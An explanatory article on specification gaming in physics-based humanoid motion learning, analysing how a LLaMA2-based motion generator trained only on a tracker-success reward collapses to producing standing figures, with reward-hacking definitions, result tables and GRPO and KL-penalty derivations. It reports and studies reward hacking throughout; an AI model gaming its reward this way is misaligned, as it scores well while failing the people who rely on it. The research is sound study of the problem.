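# Specification gaming in physics-based humanoid motion learning: why a tracking reward alone can teach a model to stand still

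## How a sentence becomes a humanoid motion, and what a tracking reward measures

Physics-based humanoid motion learning is a field between computer animation and robotics. Researchers train neural networks to move a human-shaped body, simulated or real, under gravity, friction and the limits of its joints and motors. In much recent work, a person types an instruction and the humanoid performs it. Usually, one network, the motion generator, turns the instruction into a sequence of body poses, and a second, the tracking policy (or tracker), drives the joints so that the body follows those poses.

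Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on an objective as written but misses what its designers wanted. For example, in *RL from Physical Feedback*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a motion generator only on whether a tracker could follow its output, and the model answered most instructions with a standing figure. Following one instruction, "kick forward", through the system shows how this could happen.

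### From the instruction to the simulated body

The generator learns from recorded human movement paired with descriptions. HumanML3D, a standard dataset, holds 14,616 motion sequences and 44,970 descriptions. *FRoM-W1* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one description, "a man kicks something or someone with his left leg."

Some generators are language models with an enlarged vocabulary. Yue and colleagues started from LLaMA2-7B and added a set of motion tokens, each standing for a short stretch of movement (four frames, in the system of Li and colleagues). Given the instruction "kick forward", the model produces motion tokens one at a time, as it would words, and a decoder turns them back into poses. Other generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a movement remains. Both kinds sample their output at random, so the same instruction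 given twice produces two different kicks.

These kicks are motions for a human body. The robot in most of this work is the Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid with 29 motorised joints, and it differs from a person in bone length, joint range, mass distribution and the way its joints are driven. Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025), in *Retargeting Matters*, call this the embodiment gap. Retargeting adapts the human motion to the robot's body. For every frame, Li and colleagues search for the joint angles that bring selected parts of the robot as close as possible to the position and orientation of the matching human parts, with an extra term that enforces the robot's joint limits. The resulting reference motion describes how a G1 might do the kick, but it is still only a list of poses. Some newer generators produce robot poses directly, and their developers retarget the training data once, in advance.

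At each moment, the tracker receives the robot's current state and the next few frames of the reference. It outputs target angles for the joints, which simple motor controllers convert into forces. *TextOp* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran such a system on a real G1, with commands such as "kick on left leg". Its generator delivered a new piece of movement 6.25 times a second, and its tracker issued joint commands 50 times a second. During training, a physics simulator, typically Isaac Gym or MuJoCo, computes how the forces move the body. The resulting movement, called the executed motion, never exactly matches the reference.

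### Why a good-looking kick can fail

A pose sequence records where the limbs are but not the forces that hold them there. *PhysMoDPO* (Zhang, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats physically realisable motions as a small subset of the motions that poses can describe, and points out that a motion can look realistic and match its text yet be impossible to execute.

For part of the kick, the whole body rests on one foot, so a torso that leans a little too far back is enough to tip the robot over, though a viewer of the animation might notice nothing. The standing foot may also drift across the floor while it bears weight, which friction would prevent. *Human2Humanoid* (2026) measures this foot skating as the share of frames in which the robot's foot slips too far sideways during ground contact. Feet can also sink into the floor or hover above it, and limbs can pass through one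 another; *ReActor* (2026) measures each of these separately. The robot's hip may also not rotate as far as the human's did. Araújo and colleagues trained separate trackers on 21 retargeted sequences and found that most were learnable, but that foot penetration, self-intersection and sudden jumps in velocity made some much harder to learn and a few impossible.

*Sample, Simulate, Select* (Memmesheimer and Behnke, 2026) tested how often a simulated humanoid stays upright while tracking generated motions, using a public generator and a public tracker with no additional training. With one sample for each of 4,184 test instructions, the robot stayed upright on 80.5%. In a smaller set of 200 instructions, the figure was 95% for walking and similar locomotion, 75% for jumps and other ballistic movements, and 50% for squats and bends. Drawing eight samples per instruction and keeping the one that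 the tracker executed best raised the full-set figure to 89.5%, so many of the failures depend on which sample is drawn. Real human recordings did no better, with 76.5% ending upright in a small control of 68 clips.

Whether a motion can be executed also depends on the controller. In *GenTrack*, Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026) stress that a clip can be well formed frame by frame and still fail with a particular controller when a foot lands or lifts. Developers can write rules against sliding or floating feet, but as Zhang and colleagues argue, such rules miss other faults, such as a badly placed centre of mass. Physical feedback is attractive because running the tracker in a simulator catches many of these faults at once.

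### One reward, two things to train

In reinforcement learning, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores what happened, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Fine-tuning starts this process from a trained model, here a generator that can already kick.

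The generator can also be viewed as a policy that chooses each motion token based on the text and the motion tokens so far. Yue and colleagues fine-tuned theirs with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several motions for the same instruction and scores each one. Training then makes motions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

A tracking reward scores whether or how closely the humanoid followed its reference motion. It can train either network, with very different consequences.

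When it trains the tracker, the reference is a given. Ling and colleagues write the objective as

J(φ; q) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ r(sₜ, qₜ) ]

where q is the reference motion, qₜ its pose at step t, sₜ the robot's state, γ a discount factor slightly below one, and φ the tracker's parameters. Only φ can change. If the reference kicks and the robot stands, the leg is in the wrong place for as long as the kick lasts, and the reward falls accordingly. Trackers do sometimes settle for standing when a movement is too hard for them, but they lose tracking reward by it. In practice developers add other terms, as Li and colleagues do with a bonus for stability and penalties that regularise the movement.

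When the reward trains the generator, developers freeze the tracker and let the reference vary. The objective becomes, in outline,

J(θ) = E[ R(q; tracker) ], with q drawn from the generator given the text

where θ stands for the generator's parameters. For Yue and colleagues R is 1 if the tracker completes the motion and 0 if it fails. Ling and colleagues use a graded version, which subtracts points for an unfinished motion, for joint and path errors and for falls. In both cases the generator can raise its score by changing what the tracker has to follow.

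Zhang and colleagues define the tracking error as ‖T(X) − X‖², where X is the generated motion and T(X) is what the body did when it tried to follow X. The expression has no term for the instruction, such as "kick forward". If X is fixed, only a better tracker can reduce the error, but if the tracker is fixed, an easier X reduces it. This difference is central to the problem but easy to overlook, because both uses of the error have the same name and often run in the same simulator.

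*FlowHMR* (2026), a system that reconstructs human movement from video, uses a frozen tracker to score its generator. The paper warns that tracking alone may favour motions that are easy to execute but depart from the video, so it adds a second reward for agreement with the true motion. Some systems train the generator and the tracker in turn. In *From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills* (2026), tracker rollouts first supply the preferences that train the generator. The generator is then frozen, and the tracker trains further using the generator's motions as references. Ling and colleagues alternate these two stages over many rounds.

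### The scores

Evaluations of these systems report two families of numbers, one for the body and one for the text.

Tracking success is the share of reference motions that the tracker completes. Papers define failure differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Yue and colleagues count a run as failed if the body strays more than 0.5 m on average from the reference at any moment, or pitches too far. Memmesheimer and Behnke mainly check whether the robot falls, with an allowance for references that crouch. Joint error measures how far the joints in the executed motion were from the reference, in radians for angles or millimetres for positions.

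The text scores rely on two encoders, networks trained to map a description and a matching motion to nearby points in a shared space. R@k is the share of cases in which the right text is among the k closest to a motion. Memmesheimer and Behnke use 32 candidate texts, so chance alone would give an R@1 of about 0.03. Text-motion distance is the average distance between a motion and its own description in the shared space.

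FID (Fréchet inception distance) ignores the pairing of text and motion. It summarises the features of all the real motions by a mean μ and a covariance Σ, does the same for the generated ones, and computes

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

Diversity measures how widely the generated motions spread in feature space. A related score, multimodality, measures the spread among several motions for one text.

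The last column below gives the values that Xie and colleagues obtained for their dataset itself, which are a useful yardstick.

| Score | Better value | What a bad value means | Dataset motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking success | High | The robot falls or strays from the reference | – |
| Joint error | Low | The robot finishes, but with a different movement | – |
| R@1 | High | Other texts fit the motion better than its own | 0.357 |
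| R@3 | High | As above, with three guesses | 0.684 |
| Text-motion distance | Low | The motion lies far from its description | 3.729 |
| FID | Low | Generated motions, as a body, differ from real ones | 0 |
| Diversity | Near the real value | If far below it, the motions are too alike | 9.150 |

Even the dataset's own motions reach an R@1 of 0.357, presumably because several descriptions in a batch can fit the same clip, so 0.30 is a fairly good score for a generator. The score also depends on where in the pipeline it is measured. In the full test of Memmesheimer and Behnke, R@1 was 0.49 for the generator's output, 0.13 after retargeting and 0.09 after execution, and it dropped similarly for real recordings. The encoders also have their own weaknesses, which become serious when they are used as rewards.

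### Specification gaming

The usual definition of specification gaming comes from DeepMind researchers Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who describe it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their main example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the failure to the task specification, since the learning algorithm worked correctly and a weaker one might never have found the trick.

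Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the closely related idea of reward hacking its first formal definition. Take a true reward, which captures what the designers want, and a proxy, which is what they actually optimise. Write J₁ and J₂ for the expected returns under the two. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

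The proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the latter. Rewarding it for both the attic and the bedroom allows no such reversal. In the kick example, a generator that always stands has higher tracking success than one that kicks on request and sometimes causes a fall, though any user would prefer the one that kicks.

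Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Nearly every proxy is therefore hackable under their definition, which leaves open whether training will actually go wrong. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test. Hacking has occurred when the proxy correlates with the true reward under a base policy, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy. This test suits fine-tuning well because the pretrained generator is the obvious base policy.

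Specification gaming occurred in simulated bodies long before anyone had defined it. In 1994 the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of blocks, selecting them for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or crawl like snakes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that they instead evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, which turned their height into speed. Some added a somersault. Sims had to let each body settle before he began measuring. His procedure could change both the creature's shape and its control, and the easy solution was to change the shape. A generator trained on a tracking reward has a similar freedom because it can change the reference motion.

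## The ablation experiment in which the generator learned to stand still

Yue and colleagues wanted to make generated motions easier for a real robot to perform, and the standing figure was a by-product. Their method, RL from Physical Feedback (RLPF), fine-tunes a motion generator with two rewards. One depends on whether a tracker can follow the motion, and the other on how well the motion fits the instruction. To see what each part contributed, they ran ablations, training further versions of the model with one part removed. The version trained without the reward for fitting the instruction learned to stand still.

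### How the training worked

Yue and colleagues first trained their LLaMA2-7B generator, which they call the "base model" in their tables, on MotionX, a collection of 81,082 motion sequences. Some of these came from motion capture and others were lower-quality estimates from video. For reinforcement learning, they used two subsets of MotionX that contain only motion capture: CMU, with 5,458 sequences from Carnegie Mellon University, and AMASS, which pools 15 older datasets, with 13,145 sequences. Because both subsets were already part of MotionX, the second stage introduced a new objective without adding recordings.

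The tracker is modelled on ExBody2, an earlier whole-body controller for humanoids, and was trained on AMASS in two steps. A teacher policy was first trained with reinforcement learning in Isaac Gym, with access to quantities a real robot cannot measure directly, such as floor friction and motor strength. A student policy then learned to copy the teacher's actions using only the robot's current and recent sensor readings. The student is the tracker that supplies the reward, and it stayed frozen while the generator trained.

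For an instruction such as "kick forward", the generator sampled 20 motions. A retargeting procedure fitted each motion to the Unitree G1 by reshaping a standard human body model to the robot's proportions, then adjusting the pose until 14 body parts lined up. The tracker tried to follow each fitted motion in Isaac Gym. The tracking reward, R_track, was 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Under the binary reward, a run in which the robot drifts just over the half-metre limit near the end scores the same as one in which it falls at once, and a clean kick scores the same as doing nothing. *Commanding Humanoid by Free-form Language* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) later called this reward conservative and warned that it can restrict the diversity of motions.

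The training also included a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the generator's output distribution moves away from that of a frozen earlier copy. For a motion m and an instruction l, Yue and colleagues compute it as

ρ − log ρ − 1, with ρ = π_ref(m | l) / π_θ(m | l),

where π_ref is the probability under the frozen copy and π_θ the probability under the model in training. The cost is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. They gave it a weight of 1.0. The paper lists one set of training settings and no separate ones for the ablations, so the version that collapsed presumably trained under this penalty too.

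### The alignment term and its missing minus sign

The second reward comes from what the paper calls the alignment verification module. Its core is a pair of encoders, E_t for text and E_m for motion, of the same kind as those behind the text scores. They learn from matching and mismatched pairs through a contrastive loss:

L = (1 − y) d² + y · max(0, μ − d)², with d = ‖E_t(text) − E_m(motion)‖.

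For a matching pair, y is 0 and only the first part remains, so training pulls the two vectors together. For a mismatched pair, y is 1 and the second part pushes the vectors apart until the distance between them is at least a margin μ.

Yue and colleagues turn this distance into a reward in two ways. Text alignment (TA) compares the generated motion with the instruction, using ‖E_t(text) − E_m(generated)‖². Motion alignment (MA) compares it with a recording of a person following the same instruction, using ‖E_m(recorded) − E_m(generated)‖². Unlike TA, MA needs a recording for every training instruction. MA probably also rewards a narrower range of motions, since a kick with the other leg may fit the words "kick forward" equally well but still be some distance from the recording.

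The paper writes both squared distances as rewards with no minus sign. Taken literally, this would reward the generator for producing motion far from its instruction. The omission is almost certainly a slip in the write-up. Yue and colleagues cite *Learning Generalizable Human Motion Generator with Reinforcement Learning*, by Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), as earlier work that built rewards from contrastive encoders. Mao and colleagues train with the same loss and define the reward as the negative squared distance, both for the text and for the human example. The results also fit a minus sign, since training with TA reduced the average text-motion distance on CMU from 4.17 to 3.65, and a reward for distance should have increased it. The code would show which sign was used, but Yue and colleagues only say on their repository page that they will release it soon.

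The settings give the tracking reward a weight of 10 and the alignment reward a weight of 2, so the full reward is presumably

R = 10 · R_track − 2 · (squared distance).

The alignment reward can outweigh the tracking reward despite its smaller weight. At test time, the average text-motion distance was 3.65 for the TA model and 7.39 for the model trained on tracking alone. If the reward encoders use a similar scale, the squared distances are roughly 13 and 55, and the weighted difference is about 80 points, compared with a maximum of 10 for tracking. This rough estimate suggests that a model trained with TA would lose far more reward by ignoring its instructions than it could gain by never falling.

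### What happened without it

The tables below cover the two test sets. "Supervised" means ordinary further training on text-motion pairs, and "filtered" means the same training on only the pairs whose motion the tracker could follow well. Human recordings provide a reference value for the text scores.

**CMU**

| Version | Success, Isaac Gym | Success, MuJoCo | FID | R@1 | R@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
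| Base model | 0.43 | 0.43 | 2.35 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Supervised | 0.36 | 0.30 | 3.18 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Supervised, filtered | 0.57 | 0.41 | 4.11 | 0.19 | 0.46 |
| Tracking and MA | 0.95 | 0.75 | 3.61 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Tracking and TA | 0.97 | 0.61 | 8.23 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Tracking only | 0.91 | 0.90 | 32.53 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Alignment only | 0.32 | 0.24 | – | – | – |
| Human recordings | – | – | – | 0.29 | 0.58 |

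**AMASS**

| Version | Success, Isaac Gym | Success, MuJoCo | FID | R@1 | R@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.48 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Supervised | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.37 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Supervised, filtered | 0.51 | 0.46 | 3.10 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Tracking and MA | 0.92 | 0.63 | 3.34 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| Tracking and TA | 0.90 | 0.66 | 4.47 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Tracking only | 0.99 | 0.99 | 41.97 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
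| Human recordings | – | – | – | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The tracker failed on more than half of the base model's motions. Training the model on the tracking reward alone roughly doubled the tracker's success rate, to 0.91 on CMU and 0.99 on AMASS. But R@3 fell from 0.49 to 0.19 on CMU and from 0.46 to 0.15 on AMASS, and FID rose more than tenfold on both. Yue and colleagues show pictures of the result in the appendix and write in the caption that the model "predominantly generates standing motion sequences".

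The MuJoCo column deserves the most attention. Yue and colleagues did all the reinforcement learning in Isaac Gym, then moved the tracker to MuJoCo without further training because earlier work had found MuJoCo's dynamics closer to those of the real world. Testing in a second simulator is sensible because it exposes motions that succeed only through some quirk of the first. The models that didn't game the reward did much worse in MuJoCo. On CMU, success fell from 0.95 to 0.75 with MA and from 0.97 to 0.61 with TA. The version trained on tracking alone lost only one point on CMU and none on AMASS. Because standing is easy in either simulator, this useless model had the highest MuJoCo success of any version on both test sets.

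The paper calls the success rate its primary metric. A developer who looked only at that number would have picked the collapsed model, which also did better on most of the finer tracking measures. In MuJoCo on AMASS, the collapsed model kept the tracked parts of the robot's body an average of 0.13 m from their reference positions, compared with 0.46 m for MA, 0.28 m for TA and 0.78 m for the base model. The only exception was the error in joint angles, which was 0.29 radians for the collapsed model and 0.28 for both MA and TA.

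Adding either alignment term restores the link to the text but lowers the success rate. In MuJoCo, it falls by 15 points with MA and 29 with TA on CMU, and by 36 and 33 on AMASS. The 0.99 was scored on the easier task of standing still, and a robot that jumps and kicks will fall more often, so shortcomings of the alignment term don't explain the whole drop.

How well the alignment terms preserve the original model depends on which score is used. R@3 was higher than the base model's in all four comparisons, and on CMU the MA model came close to the human recordings. FID got worse in all four, especially for TA on CMU, where it rose from 2.35 to 8.23. The TA model also had a lower R@1 than the base model on CMU, even though its motions were closer to their texts on average. So the generated motions fit their instructions fairly well, but as a set they resemble human movement less than before.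 Yue and colleagues write that the method does not sacrifice diversity, but they report no diversity score, and the FID values give some reason to doubt the claim.

### The other ablations

Removing the tracking reward and keeping only the text-alignment reward had the opposite effect, making the motions harder to execute. On CMU, success fell from the base model's 0.43 in both simulators to 0.32 in Isaac Gym and 0.24 in MuJoCo. A plausible reason is that matching the text more closely requires more pronounced movement, which gives the robot more opportunities to fall, but the paper does not test this. Ordinary supervised training also lowered success, from 0.43 to 0.36 on CMU and from 0.48 to 0.40 on AMASS.

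The obvious alternative to reinforcement learning is filtered fine-tuning, which takes less compute. A developer runs the tracker over the recorded data, discards what it cannot follow and trains on the rest. In Isaac Gym this raised success to 0.57 on CMU and 0.51 on AMASS, far short of what reinforcement learning achieved. In MuJoCo it made almost no difference compared with the base model. Text scores were also worse than with supervised training on all the data: R@3 was three points lower on both test sets, and FID rose from 3.18 to 4.11 on CMU and from 1.37 to 3.10 on AMASS. Presumably the filter discards many demanding movements, so the model has fewer chances to learn them. A complete collapse seems unlikely with this method, because each remaining example is still a human movement paired with its own description. But the filter also selects for trackable motion, though more weakly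 than a tracking reward does, and the text scores move in the same direction.

In a further ablation, Yue and colleagues replaced the tracker that supplies the reward with PHC (Perpetual Humanoid Control), a controller that works from the positions of points on the body and cannot run on a real robot. They then tested the resulting generator with the usual ExBody2-style tracker. Success on CMU was 0.91 in Isaac Gym and 0.65 in MuJoCo, only a little below the full method with MA. A generator that had learned only PHC's peculiarities should have done badly with another tracker, so what it learned about executable motion seems to carry over, at least between these two.

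The PHC version also has the best text scores of any reinforcement-learning version on AMASS, with an FID of 1.84 and an R@3 of 0.61. The paper does not report how many of the training motions each tracker could follow, so the experiment cannot establish that a more capable tracker makes the generator simplify its motions less.

### How far the evidence goes

The claim that the outputs were "predominantly" standing figures is based on pictures. Yue and colleagues did not count the standing figures or measure how far the limbs moved. The project page has side-by-side videos of RLPF and supervised fine-tuning for instructions such as jumping jacks and a jump with a spin, but none of the collapsed model. The poor text scores are good evidence of semantic collapse, the loss of the link between instruction and motion, but they do not identify the motion that remained. They would be just as poor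 if the model had answered every instruction with the same slow walk. The small position errors give some indirect support for standing, since a figure that stays in one place has little opportunity to drift from its reference.

The collapse was probably not total either. Yue and colleagues do not state how many candidates they used for the retrieval scores. If they used 32, as Memmesheimer and Behnke did in their tests, a generator that ignored all its instructions would reach an R@3 of about 0.09 by chance. The observed 0.19 and 0.15 are somewhat higher, which would fit a model that still responded to a few instructions. With a larger pool, chance would be lower and the remaining link between instructions and motion stronger.

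The paper gives one number for each model and test set, with no repeated runs from different random seeds, no error bars and no test-set sizes. Some numbers also differ slightly between tables. For example, the text-motion distance for MA on CMU is 3.63 in one and 3.54 in another. The main result still holds, because a fall in R@3 from 0.56 to 0.19 is far too large to be sampling error, but the finer comparisons are unreliable. In MuJoCo, MA does better than TA on CMU and slightly worse on AMASS, so these results don't establish which of them keeps the robot upright more often.

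On CMU in Isaac Gym, the version trained on tracking alone scored 0.91, below both MA (0.95) and TA (0.97). This is puzzling because that version had no competing reward and was trained in the same simulator. Training may have stopped while the model was still improving, or scores may vary by several points from run to run. The paper includes no training curves, which would have helped explain the result and shown whether the text scores fell gradually or all at once.

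The collapse occurred with one generator, one tracker and one robot, so the result may not generalise. With another tracker, the generator might settle on a different safe movement, such as a crouch. AMASS includes recordings from CMU, so the two test sets may overlap and should not count as fully independent confirmations.

The result fits the formal definitions of reward hacking fairly well. The tracking-only and MA versions meet the condition of Skalse and colleagues if MuJoCo success is the proxy and R@3 stands in for the true reward, because the two scores rank the models in opposite orders. The drop in R@3 below the base model's value also fits one part of the test in *Correlated Proxies*. The test also requires the proxy and true reward to be correlated in the base model, but the ablation paper does not report whether the base model's more trackable motions also matched their texts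 better.

Yue and colleagues removed the alignment term on purpose. When they introduce the module, they warn that optimising for tracking alone may compromise the match with the text, and they use the ablation to argue for including the alignment term. The ablation is therefore a demonstration, unlike Sims's falling creatures, which surprised him. It allows a direct comparison because the missing reward is the only announced difference between the models, but it cannot show how often developers make this mistake in practice or how long they take to notice it.

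### Training the tracker as well

Yue and colleagues named the frozen tracker as the main limitation of their 2025 paper. They had trained it on a limited, fixed dataset, and they suggested that future work should train it jointly with the generator so that the pair could handle less familiar motions. Their 2026 version, published at the European Conference on Computer Vision, adds such a method, Hierarchical RLPF, which optimises the generator and the tracker iteratively. According to the abstract, both RLPF and Hierarchical RLPF greatly outperform the baselines in producing feasible motions while keeping them aligned with the text.

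Co-training could plausibly reduce the advantage of standing still, because kicks earn the full tracking reward more often as the tracker gets better at them. But a standing figure would still earn that reward from any competent tracker, so co-training alone does not remove the loophole. If the generator had already collapsed to standing still, co-training might even make the problem worse, because the tracker would have little else to practise on. The 2026 version keeps the alignment module.

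## Why a tracking reward with no text in it favours standing still

Once Yue and colleagues had removed the alignment term, the reward no longer depended on the instruction, so the generator could ignore the instruction without losing reward. It is harder to explain why the generator ended up producing standing, out of all the motions a tracker can follow, and there is much less evidence about this.

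### Ignoring the instruction costs nothing

Let c be an instruction, m a motion, and π(m | c) the probability that the generator answers c with m. A tracking reward R(m) depends on the motion alone. The generator's expected reward is therefore

J(π) = Σ_c p(c) Σ_m π(m | c) R(m) = Σ_m π̄(m) R(m),

where p(c) is the share of training examples that carry instruction c, and π̄(m) = Σ_c p(c) π(m | c) is the generator's overall rate of producing m. Only the overall rates matter. If "kick" and "wave" come up equally often, a generator that waves when told to kick and kicks when told to wave earns exactly as much as an obedient one. So does a generator that never looks at the text and draws its motions at random from π̄. Every generator has a counterpart of this kind with the same reward, including the best one. The simplest optimal policy finds the single motion with the highest R and repeats it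 forever.

The argument shows that a generator can ignore the text and still be optimal, but not that it must ignore the text to be optimal. If the tracker could complete some kick and some wave every time, a generator that produced exactly those motions on request would also be optimal. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes this degeneracy for any reward that is either 0 or 1, where infinitely many distributions reach the same maximum. In practice, kicks fail more often than standing does, so the reward favours standing still whatever the text asks for.

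Semantic collapse is different from the loss of variety that reward maximisation tends to cause anyway. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that if one output has the highest reward, the optimal policy puts all its probability on that output, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With a reward that took the text into account, the model would produce the same kick every time for "kick" and the same wave every time for "wave", so its motions would lack variety but still match the text.

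A standard identity from information theory separates the two losses:

H(m) = I(c; m) + H(m | c).

The total variety of the motions, H(m), is the sum of I, the part that depends on the instruction, and the part that remains when the instruction is fixed. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) used this identity to study language models trained as agents. They found models whose written reasoning varied from sample to sample but was much the same for every input. Their estimate of I correlated with final performance at +0.39, while entropy, the usual measure of variety, correlated slightly negatively. This suggests that a motion model could still have a high diversity score after its motions had stopped depending on the text. A retrieval score such as R@3 is a better check because, like I, it roughly measures how much the motions depend on the text.

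### One GRPO update

Suppose the generator samples eight motions for "kick forward" and the tracker completes three of them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the sample's advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers that sample's probability. For binary rewards with a success share p, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the advantages as

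success: √((1 − p)/p)  failure: −√(p/(1 − p)).

With p = 3/8, each success gets about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. If the three successes are two standing figures and a small shuffle, and the five failures are real kicks, the update makes standing more likely and kicking less likely. Successful kicks would have received the same +1.29, because the calculation doesn't use the words "kick forward".

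Training reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare. If only one of eight samples succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65. With the 20 samples per instruction that Yue and colleagues used, a lone success would have an advantage of 4.36. This matters most for difficult instructions such as a backflip, where the lone success may well be a figure that hardly moves.

If all eight motions succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the numerator and the standard deviation are both zero. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) sets the resulting 0/0 to zero. The tracking reward then has no effect on that instruction, whether the motions are kicks or standing figures. The same happens if all eight fail.

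Vojnovic and Yun also note that multiplying all the rewards by a constant leaves the advantages unchanged. The weight of 10 that Yue and colleagues gave the tracking reward could therefore matter only relative to another reward, and should have made no difference in the version trained on tracking alone.

### Graded rewards and slower motion

Unlike a binary reward, a reward based on tracking error still distinguishes between motions when they all succeed. Error generally grows with speed, so this reward tends to favour slower motions. If a tracker's body lags one control step, 0.02 seconds, behind the reference, a foot moving at 5 m/s is 10 cm out of place, a foot moving at 1 m/s is 2 cm out, and a resting foot has no error. Real trackers make more complicated errors, partly because they see the next few frames in advance, but a motionless reference is still about the easiest one to match.

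GRPO maintains this pressure even when the differences in error are small. If four slow kicks have an error of 4 cm and four fast ones an error of 5 cm, the slow ones get an advantage of +1 and the fast ones −1. Errors of 4.0 and 4.1 cm would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. A generator trained this way could gradually slow its kicks down, since each slightly slower version is easier to follow. Under a binary reward, a vigorous kick whose error stays within the limit scores as well as a slow one.

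Zhang and colleagues use the negative squared tracking error as a reward. They add task rewards partly to prevent "degenerate solutions (e.g., static motion)", and when they trained on the tracking reward alone, they found it tended to favour "overly conservative motions". They trained on preference pairs and do not report a full collapse, so this only partly supports the argument. A graded reward may favour standing still more than a binary one does, even though it carries more information about tracking and a developer might reasonably expect it to be safer.

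### Why standing and not some other easy motion

Any motion that the tracker always completes would earn the full binary reward, whether a slow walk, a shallow crouch or a raised arm. Several plausible factors could explain why the model favours standing in particular, but Yue and colleagues tested none of them.

The most obvious reason is that standing leaves more margin for error. The generator samples its tokens at random, so training in effect scores a range of similar motions. A small change to a kick can make the figure lose its balance, while a standing figure stays up after a similar change. Errors by the tracker matter in the same way. The collapsed model's success in MuJoCo shows how much margin standing has, although surviving a change of simulator could not have earned any reward during training. A robot lying on the floor would have even more margin, but Yue and colleagues' pitch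 limit probably rules that out.

How often a pose appears in the human data may also matter, because GRPO can only reinforce motions that the generator samples. Many recordings presumably begin or end with someone standing, so the base model probably gives standing some probability for almost any instruction. If that probability is 10%, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 samples shows standing. The chance is only 2% for an odd but equally safe pose with a probability of 0.1%.

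The third candidate is that all instructions share one set of parameters. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, work out how an update on one output changes the probability of another. If Uᵢ is the gradient of output i's log-probability with respect to the parameters, an update on output j with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η changes the log-probability of i by approximately

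η Aⱼ (Uᵢ · Uⱼ).

Huang and colleagues found that when a language model answers mathematics problems, two solutions that use the same method have a much more positive product Uᵢ · Uⱼ than two that use different methods. They compared outputs for the same prompt, but the formula also holds across prompts. A standing figure sampled for "kick" consists of much the same tokens as one sampled for "wave", so reinforcing the first probably makes the second more likely. Reinforcing a successful kick mostly helps with instructions about kicking, whereas standing could be reinforced on nearly every one of thousands of instructions.

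Researchers could test these ideas fairly easily by removing the standing frames from the training data and checking whether the generator learns to do something other than stand still. They could also compute Uᵢ · Uⱼ for standing motions sampled under different instructions.

### What a KL penalty changes

Yue and colleagues also trained with a KL penalty, which does depend on the instruction. With a penalty of weight β, the objective for one instruction is

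Σ_m π(m | c) R(m) − β Σ_m π(m | c) log[π(m | c) / π_ref(m | c)],

where π_ref again stands for the frozen base model. To find the best π, define

π*(m | c) = π_ref(m | c) · exp(R(m)/β) / Z(c),

where Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for π_ref and substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z(c) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the same result for policies conditioned on a prompt. Korbak and colleagues interpret this result as a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. Here the evidence concerns only whether the robot can do the motion, so any dependence of π* on the instruction comes from the prior.

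An example with invented numbers shows when the tracking reward outweighs the base model's prior. For the instruction "kick", the base model kicks with probability 0.6, waves with probability 0.3 and stands with probability 0.1. The tracker's expected success is 0.4 for the kick, 0.7 for the wave and 0.99 for standing. At β = 1, the kick's weight is 0.6 · exp(0.4) ≈ 0.90, the wave's is 0.3 · exp(0.7) ≈ 0.60 and standing's is 0.1 · exp(0.99) ≈ 0.27. Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the probabilities in the third row of the table.

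| | Kick | Wave | Stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Expected tracking success | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 51% | 34% | 15% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 1% | 14% | 85% |

The ratio of standing to kicking is (0.1/0.6) · exp(0.59/β), so standing becomes more likely than kicking once β falls below about 0.33. At β = 0.05, standing has 99% of the probability. The same happens with other instructions. If the base model responds to "wave" with a wave 80% of the time, a kick 10% and a standing figure 10%, the optimal model at β = 0.1 produces a standing figure 69% of the time, so two instructions that used to produce different motions now both mostly produce standing.

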